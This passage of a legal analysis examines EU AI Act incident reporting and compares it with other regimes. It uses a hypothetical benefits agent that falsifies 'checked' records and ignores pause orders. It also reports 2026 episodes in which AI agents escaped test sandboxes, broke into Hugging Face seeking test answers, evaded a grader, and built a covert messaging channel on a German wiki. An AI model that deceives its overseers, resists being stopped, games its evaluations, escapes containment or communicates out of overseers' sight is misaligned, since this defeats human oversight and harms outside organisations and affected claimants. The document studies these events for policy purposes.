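The agent firm can verify a hospital stay, but whether the GDPR or equality law has been infringed is a legal question that a court may take years to decide. If the reporting period started only with a ruling, point (c) would give no early warning. The better view is that the firm must report once it knows facts that, on a reasonable reading of the law, amount to an infringement, and has reason to connect them with the agent. Its first report can state that the legal position is disputed.

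The firm will rarely have those facts. Only the city knows whether national law permits it to automate decisions, how caseworkers reviewed a claim, and what it told a claimant who asked for an explanation. When the city reports false entries or a failed pause, the firm should immediately ask for that information, the number of decisions affected, and any pattern among the claimants.

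## General-purpose models and the episodes of 2026

In the benefits case, the agent runs on another firm's language model. If that model is among the most capable on the market, the model firm must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The model firm's duty has applied since August 2025, so it was in force throughout 2026, when agents from several AI developers left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems.

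### What counts as a serious incident for a model

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities needed for this classification if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission can designate other models. Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay".

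The Act has no separate definition of a serious incident for models. Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, and a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not provide a definition for models either, because the European Commission (2025) expressly excluded reports under Article 55 from it.

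Read literally, the definition would require a model provider to report only when a system built on its model malfunctions. Recital 115 supports a broader reading, since it refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". The difference rarely matters, because a model can do little harm until someone connects it to tools, and by then it is part of a system. It could matter if thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because the theft may lead to serious harm later even though no system has malfunctioned.

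### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The most detailed rules on these reports are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out safety and security commitments that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has the same legal duty as the others but must show compliance another way.

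Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents. Signatories must look for them in media reports, research papers and incident databases as well as in their own records, and must give customers and users a way to report them. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
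|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A provider must report a serious incident if it reasonably suspects that the model contributed. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it must then update the report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

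The Code's five-day deadline goes further than the Act, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the outcomes in Article 3(49). It makes more sense to read the Code as requiring a report of any serious breach, since it lists a breach as a separate outcome alongside death and the disruption of infrastructure. A provider could still argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the outcomes in Article 3(49). A signatory that does not report a serious breach may therefore break its commitment without clearly infringing Article 55, and the Commission can fine providers only for infringing the Act.

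The Code is also vague about which events are serious enough to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

The Commission has supplied a reporting form but not the criteria. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the template to 4 November 2025 and explains that its fields follow the information required under the Code, including the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and the root cause. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the Commission's position that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

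### Loss of control and near misses

The Code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes it lists include deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* quotes a Commission statement that also counts loss of control as a systemic risk under the Act.

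A provider must assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, but it does not have to report every sign of it. None of the Code's reporting deadlines refers to loss of control, so no deadline starts if a model does not stop when ordered to and nothing else happens.

The Code still requires signatories to take near misses into account when they identify risks. If a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the provider must revise its safety assessment of that model and give the AI Office the new version. A report on a serious incident must also include any related patterns found through monitoring, such as data on earlier near misses.

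Suppose the model firm learns that agents built on its model have ignored 200 orders to pause at different customers, without causing harm. It has no incident to report within 15 days, but it can hardly leave its assessment unchanged. The AI Office may then learn of the problem from the revised assessment, though this depends heavily on the firm's own judgment of whether the ignored orders undermine its earlier conclusion. If one customer's household later suffers serious harm, the firm must mention the 200 near misses in its report on that incident.

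### One company or two

Under Article 75(1) and (1a), as amended by the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises an AI system as well as its underlying model if the same company developed both. Serious-incident reports about the system then go to the AI Office instead of the national authority. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the rule also covers companies in the same group, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling the system through a subsidiary.

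The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. This could affect ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine shortly before Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* appeared in September 2026. National authorities continue to supervise AI in products covered by Annex I, and in fields such as law enforcement, border management and financial services. None of these exceptions obviously covers a city benefits office.

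In the original benefits case, the two firms are unrelated and have separate reporting lines. The agent firm must report the hospital stay to the national authority no later than 28 June 2028. Suppose it tells the model firm on 16 June that the model generated the false entry. If the model has systemic risk and the model firm has signed the Code, the model firm must report to the AI Office by 1 July. If ordinary code in the agent caused the false entry, the wrong decision and the failed pause, the model firm has nothing to report.

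The two-firm arrangement leaves a gap in reporting before harm occurs. At stages 1 and 2, the agent firm must inform the national authority under Article 20(2) if the agent presents a risk. Article 55 contains no equivalent duty to warn of a particular risk, so the AI Office may not be told even if the cause lies in the model. Yet the model firm is best placed to notice that the same fault affects customers in several countries.

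In a variant of the case, one company makes both the model and the agent. It sends the AI Office its warning about the risk, its report on the agent under Article 73 and its report on the model under Article 55. The city also informs the AI Office, because the office has taken over the national authority's role. The AI Office can therefore both examine the model and order the company to correct the agent.

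In this variant, the AI Office has to understand national benefits law and the routines of one local office to establish how caseworkers used the false entries. A national authority could probably investigate this more easily, so the AI Office would need its help despite being formally in charge.

### Agents outside their test environments

The best-known episode of 2026 began as a test of hacking skills. In July, OpenAI agents got out of their test environment onto the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the intrusion had not affected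 its customers' other models and datasets.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' production systems, as Hardwareluxx also reports. The models were meant to be isolated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

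In another episode, between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results, exchange answers and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions and to exploit security flaws in the site, though there was no break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

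None of these agents was a high-risk AI system. The high-risk rules had not started to apply, but the agents would not qualify in 2028 either, because a hacking test is neither a use listed in Annex III nor part of a regulated product. Breaking into a hospital's or benefits office's computers would not make an agent high-risk. Articles 14, 20 and 73 therefore do not apply to these episodes, which leaves the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

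### Whether the Act covers accidents in testing

Those rules may not apply either. Article 2(8), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they reach the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers consider testing outside the Act's scope for this reason. If they are right, Article 55 did not require a developer to report an escape that involved only unreleased models.

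A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees. The official accepts that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but says the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gives Hugging Face as an example.

This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. When a model breaks out of a test, no company has supplied it, even if its actions affect the market.

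Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This looks more helpful to the Commission, but an agent that accidentally escapes into another company's servers is not undergoing such testing, even though it is in the real world. Article 3(57) defines the testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and verify that the system conforms to the Act.

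The Commission has a better argument, based on what counts as the same model. Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model is placed on the market, so it doesn't protect a company that tests a model its customers already use. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. On that approach, a new version of a model already on sale is not a pre-market model, even if no customer has used the new version. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

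A model from a new pre-training run is harder to bring within the Act if the company has never released it. The Hugging Face case raises this issue because OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that in-house models are outside the Act's scope.

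Recital 97 partly supports her view. It exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If a developer uses an unreleased model every day to write and check the code for its public chatbot, the model is arguably essential to a service, and the developer is no longer just testing it.

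A recital cannot override Article 2(8), though, and the article's plain wording still excludes a model that a company uses only for research. The Act therefore probably covers an escape during testing if the model, or another version of it, was already on the EU market, but probably not the escape of an entirely new research model. A single accident can involve both kinds. If one of the models at Hugging Face was on the market, OpenAI could not leave it out of a report on the ground that the other was only a research model.

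The exclusion also applies only to the AI Act. Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with other applicable EU law, so a developer whose agent copies personal data from a European server may still be liable under the GDPR.

### Whether the episodes caused a listed harm

Even if the Act applies, an event is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). No report of the Hugging Face intrusion mentions an injury, and the platform survived with its customers' other data intact, so points (a) and (b) are unlikely to apply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists in November that agents had entered other companies' services and caused damage, according to ECO. The cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding servers is not obviously serious harm to property under point (d).

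Point (c) may be more promising for the Commission. If an agent opened private files about people in the EU, the developer may have infringed the GDPR. The AI Office would need to know what the agents read, not just which systems they entered. The large-scale test in the draft guidance would not apply.

The Code is much clearer about Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. A cyberattack in which a signatory's model takes part is a cybersecurity breach, and if the breach is serious, the five-day deadline applies even if no one suffers a listed harm.

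The German wiki is a harder case. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the Code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. Most of the agents were writing on pages that anyone could edit. A few thousand unwanted pages on a little-used site are a nuisance for its owner. For human oversight, it matters more that the agents had built a channel for messaging each other outside their developer's systems. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not take that into account.

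Virkkunen's list of affected sites, as Punto Informatico reports it, includes Australian and American ones. Unlike Article 73, Article 55 does not tie reporting to where the incident happened. If an agent's intrusion into an Australian health service led to a patient's death, the provider of a model on the EU market should probably report it, since the same model could cause the same harm in Europe. Point (c) would rarely apply if the agent only read patient records there, because the point concerns obligations under EU law.

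### What the companies reported

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the summer's intrusions before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August.

OpenAI did not report every episode. Soares, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Commission has acknowledged a missing report about an episode in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the Commission thinks the Act required this report, it must think that Article 55 can apply to a test that goes wrong. It must also think that either the episode led to a listed harm or a security breach under the Code is enough to require one.

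The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could object to being fined for not filing the report before that date. The Commission could answer that a provider remains in breach until it files, so the infringement continued into the period when fines were possible.

OpenAI did file an incident report on the German wiki episode. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but did not disclose when it had received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date is crucial, because Article 55 requires a report without undue delay and the agents had been active since the spring. OpenAI did not publicly confirm the episode until 5 September. The filing does not prove that a report was compulsory, since a careful company might report a doubtful case.

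| Episode | Outcome listed in Article 3(49) | Serious breach under the Code | Report to the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, before the public knew |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, before the public knew |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | None apparent | Doubtful | Yes, on an undisclosed date |
| OpenAI models and RubyGems | None apparent | Depends on what the models did | No, according to Soares |

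OpenAI treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and handled the Hugging Face episode as a conventional security incident. Euronews quotes the company as saying that it and the wider AI community "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment". The EU rules do lack a clear standard, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so because this helps to excuse a late report. A company's security team knows how to respond to a break-in at another firm but has much less guidance on how to handle thousands of agents that leave each other notes.

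Outside testing creates another gap in reporting, because Article 55 places the duty on the model's provider, not on whoever runs the test. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen said some of the year's incidents occurred at independent organisations that evaluate models. If an evaluator's agent acts on the live internet without permission, the AI Office may learn of it only if the evaluator tells the provider. The provider can require the evaluator by contract to report such events within a day.

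### What the Commission has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq. One set covered model security, independent external testing and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports more than 30 recipients for the copyright set alone. But Virkkunen, quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, said that the safety questions went to about 10 companies and the copyright questions to about 20, so 30 is probably the approximate total for both sets. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

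These requests mainly covered duties that every provider of a model with systemic risk has, whether or not its agents have escaped. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. "Investigating" may overstate how far the matter had gone. Virkkunen said in November that the first step is always a request for information and that the Commission can also open investigations, which suggests that it had not yet opened one.

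The Commission's questions about the incidents themselves followed on Friday, 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. The answer about the models could largely settle whether Article 2(8) applies, if it shows which were already on the market.

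Virkkunen said she was asking because the Commission lacked an overall picture, despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Outside researchers uncovered the German wiki, which is a good reason for the Code to require signatories to look beyond their own logs. KIRO 7 reports that the Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in AI companies.

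If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By early November, the Commission had not announced any infringement finding or fine over the episodes.

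Withdrawing a model from the European market would do little about an unreleased model that a company tests in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, also expects providers to reply that they have fixed the fault or replaced the model. He suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its provider has solved the problem. Such safeguards would address the escapes more directly than market withdrawal, provided the Commission can show that the Act covers the tests in which the escapes happened.

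## Reporting before harm: other regimes and the case for a lower threshold

At stages 1 and 2 of the benefits case, the agent firm may have to repair the agent and warn the authority of a risk, but it usually has no serious incident to report. EU laws on medical devices, network security and aviation require some reports when harm is possible but has not happened. California and New York have written reporting rules specifically for AI, which cover models that deceive their developers. Whether the EU should lower its reporting threshold for AI depends partly on how well these rules would work for a system that misleads its overseers.

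### Near misses and hazards

A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and it can last for months. If the agent finds a household ineligible because of a payslip it never opened, and a caseworker happens to notice before the payments stop, that is a near miss. The agent's tendency to make false entries is a hazard, which remains after the caseworker corrects the file. A legislator can easily set a reporting deadline for a near miss because it happens on a particular date, but a hazard may have no obvious start date from which to count.

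In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which AI "could plausibly lead" to harm. Because a hazard can be a circumstance, the term covers a standing defect as well as a near miss. The false entries and the ignored pause are serious AI hazards if losing benefits could plausibly do serious harm to someone's health. The OECD's definitions do not oblige anyone to report.

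Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions of an AI incident require actual harm, while some public databases also collect events that could have caused it. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts a "near harm event". A researcher could therefore find the benefits agent in a public database before any authority had received a serious-incident report about it.

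### Applying other triggers to the benefits case

The table applies each test to the agent's behaviour alone, leaving aside which products and companies the law covers.

| Regime | Trigger | Stage 1: false entries | Stage 2: ignored pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI hazard (no duty to report) | "could plausibly lead" to harm | Met | Met |
| Medical Device Regulation | "led, might have led or might lead" to death or serious harm to health | Probably met | Probably met |
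| NIS2 Directive, compulsory reports | An incident "capable of causing" severe disruption or considerable damage | Arguable | Probably met |
| NIS2 Directive, voluntary reports | Incidents, threats and near misses | Available | Available |
| EU aviation occurrence reporting | A safety event that "could endanger" people if nobody corrects it | Met | Met |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not met | Not met |

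### Medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat (as quoted on the *Medical Devices* page of HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency). The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2023-3* (2023), the EU guidance on these terms, confirms that the potential for such an outcome is enough. The Commission used nearly the same words as the Regulation in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but the legislature dropped them.

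A false "checked" entry could meet this test because it might let a wrong refusal through, and the refusal might leave someone without medication, as happens in stage 3. This chain of events is long, but the definition includes indirect effects and sets no minimum probability. An ignored pause might lead to the same result. A manufacturer could still argue that a false entry about a minor document could not realistically lead to an injury.

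Article 88 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) also requires manufacturers to report a "statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of incidents that are not serious, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. This trigger fits the earlier example of the benefits agent well. No single false entry was remarkable, but the city found 30 among 15,000, when the declared rate would produce one or two.

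### Network security

NIS2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and public administration. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Under Article 23(3), an organisation must report an incident that has caused, or "is capable of causing", severe operational disruption or financial loss. It must also report one that could cause other people considerable material or non-material damage. An organisation may therefore have to report before such damage occurs, but only once an event has compromised data or services.

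Whether stage 1 meets that condition is debatable. A false entry makes the claimant's file wrong, which arguably compromises its integrity. But a security specialist might reply that integrity means protection against unauthorised changes, and the agent had permission to write the entry. That objection does not apply to stage 2, because the supervisor had withdrawn the permission. An agent that keeps changing the payment file after an order to pause, at 500 claims a day, could cause considerable damage to others.

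An event that did not compromise the data may still be a near miss. Fraunhofer's *Near Miss* page gives the EU definition as an event that "could have compromised" data or services but was prevented or did not materialise. Article 30 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily, and doing so creates no additional duties for them.

The legislature reached this arrangement after a dispute much like the one over AI. The Parliament opposed extending the duty beyond actual security incidents, while the Council wanted organisations to report at least those incidents that could cause significant harm. As a result, organisations must report a compromise that has occurred and could do serious damage, and may report voluntarily when nothing has been compromised.

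In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission treats an incident reported under NIS2 as a serious AI incident only if it has actually caused severe and irreversible disruption. The forward-looking part of NIS2 therefore does not carry over to AI.

### Aviation

Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers people or an aircraft, or "could endanger" them if nobody corrects it. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain other staff must report a listed occurrence within 72 hours of learning of it if it may represent a significant risk to aviation safety. They can report other events voluntarily. The list in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018 includes a crew misinterpreting an automation mode or cockpit information in a way that could have endangered the aircraft.

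That entry closely parallels stage 1, in which caseworkers rely on a misleading display. Stage 2 resembles a control that does not respond to the pilot. If benefits offices had a similar rule, both events would be reportable, and the caseworker or supervisor would have a personal duty to report them. The AI Act instead places its duties on companies and public bodies.

The rules normally bar employers from punishing staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Internationally, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention requires investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

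### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four types of critical safety incident require harm to have occurred. Loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

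The fourth trigger in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, does not require confirmed harm. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its own developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" in place. Gomez and colleagues compared this clause with the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident and concluded that no other current trigger in either law works without confirmed harm, with a partial exception for the EU definition's point on fundamental rights.

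The clause has three limits:

- **Frontier models only.** The developer must have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The state encourages reports about other models but does not require them.
- **Outside certain tests.** Behaviour does not count if it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The behaviour must demonstrate a greater risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or the model evading the control of its developer or user.

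Neither stage of the benefits case meets this test, even if the first limit is ignored. In the first stage, the agent deceives caseworkers, but the clause protects only the developer's controls and monitoring. In the second, an agent that openly ignores a pause deceives nobody, and one that replies "paused" and carries on deceives the supervisor, who is not the developer either. The facts would fit better if one company made both the model and the agent, and the false records went into that company's own monitoring. Even then, stopped benefits in one city would be weak evidence of a catastrophe on that scale.

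The words "deceptive techniques" and "to subvert" also raise the question of intent, which the AI Act's oversight rules avoid. A developer could argue that a model that reports unfinished work as finished is careless and is not using a deceptive technique against anyone.

The clause fits the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face more closely. Perez describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to be isolated from each other, built a message board and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. The exclusion for tests may not apply, because the evaluation measured hacking skills and was not designed to elicit deception of the developer. Reports in California must also state whether an incident involved internal use of a model. A developer therefore cannot assume that California's law excludes unreleased models, whereas there is serious doubt about whether the EU Act covers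 them.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has substantively the same four types of incident as California's law, so the result for the benefits case is the same. The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Because a reasonable belief is enough, a company gains little by delaying its formal conclusion. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement starts in January 2027, and the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

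An earlier version of the bill came closer to a general near-miss rule. In a March 2025 text published by the New York State Senate, a "safety incident" had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and one type involved a model acting autonomously. The ignored pause might have met the second element but would have failed the first, because critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The American laws do not always require actual harm, but where they don't, they require a connection to a catastrophe. A behavioural trigger for hiring or benefits systems would need a different measure of severity.

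### The case for lowering the EU threshold

A harm-based trigger works badly for this kind of defect because the defect also hides the harm. Suppose ten cities each use the agent for 10,000 claims, and one in every 100 undetected wrong decisions seriously harms someone's health. On the earlier figures, if the records are accurate, 200 wrong decisions reach households and seriously harm two people. If false entries mislead the caseworkers, 1,200 reach households and seriously harm 12. Suppose 60% of the harm is traced to the agent when the records are accurate, but only 10% when every file is marked "checked". The authority can then expect 1.2 reports in either case, although the product with false records does six times as much harm.

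The two totals match exactly only with these percentages, but any fall in the share of harm that people trace to the agent hides part of the extra harm.

People are an important source of incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a system misleads the people who watch it, they will not make some of those reports.

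A second reason is that some patterns are visible only across companies. Suppose 30 firms build agents on the same model, and each has declared that no more than 1% of orders to pause will fail. An update to the model raises the true rate to 10%. If each firm's customers order ten pauses a month, each firm will see one failure a month on average. Even at the declared 1%, a firm would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten orders, so it could attribute the failure to chance. An authority with all the figures would see about 30 failures in 300 orders instead of the expected three.

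In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines. The United States set up its confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response.

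The Commission aims to give early warning of "potentially harmful patterns", which also supports an earlier trigger for reporting. That aim is a fair standard for judging the current definition, even though it cannot change what the definition means.

The current threshold also treats similar products differently. Under medical-device law, a manufacturer must report an incident in which an infusion pump's software keeps running after a stop command, even if a nurse disconnects the pump in time. Article 73 does not require a report when the benefits agent continues after being paused and the city cuts off its access in time. A stricter rule for pumps is defensible because they can kill within minutes, but the AI Act classifies benefits systems as high-risk because their mistakes can also do serious damage.

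### Objections and replies

The Commission's concern about over-reporting is justified if every event that "might lead" to harm becomes reportable. Suppose the benefits agent makes one false entry in 10,000, its declared rate, and a city makes 5,000 entries a month. The city will see about one false entry every two months. If 200 such cities use the agent, the authorities will receive about 100 reports a month about a product that performs as declared.

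Requiring reports before harm occurs can produce a very large number of them, but regulators can adapt, as they have for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million medical device reports a year, including reports of malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Since 2018, the agency has let manufacturers summarise many malfunctions in quarterly reports. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also allows periodic summaries of similar incidents in some circumstances. This experience supports reporting rates and patterns rather than each event separately.

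*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw incident counts don't show whether an AI system is more harmful or just more widely used. To interpret 20 failed attempts to pause a system, an authority needs to know whether staff tried 25 times or 25,000.

Weak authorities are a more immediate problem. Many Member States were slow to set up their supervisors. If near misses counted as serious incidents, a small office could spend its time on minor events to meet the seven-day deadline in Article 73(8). The legislature could avoid this by creating a separate channel for near misses without that deadline, though it would still have to pay people to read the reports.

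Providers might also test less if every bad result produced a report. California's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour answers much of this objection, and an EU rule should include a similar one. The exclusion should not cover tests that affect outsiders, because the developer's interest in testing freely matters much less once an agent reaches someone else's computers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

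A further objection is that triggers such as "deceptive" and "materially increased" are too vague. Gomez and colleagues criticise the AI Act's existing definition on similar grounds, because developers cannot readily observe an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations in their data. They contrast that definition with the EU's rules for financial firms, which use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. A trigger for lost oversight could be just as concrete. For example, if an authorised person used the stop procedure in the manual and the system continued beyond the stated stopping time, the provider would have to report it, and nobody would have to decide whether the system meant to resist.

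The best objection to a lower threshold in Article 73 is that Article 20(2) already requires a report before harm. The benefits agent presents a risk on the earlier figures, so the authority should already have received a warning, which a report under the lower threshold would mostly duplicate.

This is largely right about serious defects, and the gap in the Act is therefore smaller than the definition of a serious incident suggests. But Article 20(2) leaves out several useful reports. It applies only once the provider knows of a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, and each of the 30 firms in the example could honestly doubt that the risk was that high. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, but Article 20 has no equivalent rule for warnings, so a warning may stay in one country while the authority evaluates the system. Article 55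 also gives the model firm no similar duty to warn, although it may be the only company able to see the whole pattern.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who proposes or already uses it | Effect on stages 1 and 2 | New legislation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader guidance | Fernández Ashman and colleagues, for interactions between AI systems | Clearer warnings under Article 20(2), but no new serious incident | No |
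| Behavioural trigger | California and New York; Gomez and colleagues for loss of developer control | An ignored pause could be reportable at once | Yes |
| Trend reports | Medical Device Regulation; Gomez and colleagues for continuing harms | A rise in false entries would be reportable | Yes, to make them compulsory |
| Confidential near-miss reports | NIS2 and aviation | The firm or the city could report either stage | Only to guarantee protection from fines |
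| "Might lead" in the definition | The Commission's 2021 proposal; Medical Device Regulation | Both stages would probably be reportable | Yes |

Guidance is the quickest remedy. The Commission could state that a provider must report a risk under Article 20(2) even if it disputes the breach, and give a failed stop and a falsified record as examples. Comments on the draft guidance have asked for other changes. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover harm that arises when several AI systems interact, and industry has mostly complained about unclear terms. Guidance cannot make a near miss count as a serious incident, because the Act requires an event that leads to harm.

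A behavioural trigger would give the fastest warning, but it needs a narrow definition. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation in three cases, whether or not harm has occurred: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of developer control. They argue that this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The benefits agent meets the last condition, since the city sees the households and the firms see the software. It probably fails the second, because most wrongly stopped payments do not cause irreversible harm.

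Their framework has a milder response for such cases, an alert, which means sharing information. A near miss leads to an alert if it has revealed a failure that affects other systems or countries. When they applied the framework to ten incidents, five called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response. One of the alerts concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, where the harm was limited but could have been severe. This suggests that a near-miss rule need not cover every incident, but the researchers selected the ten incidents themselves, so the result cannot show how many reports such a rule would produce.

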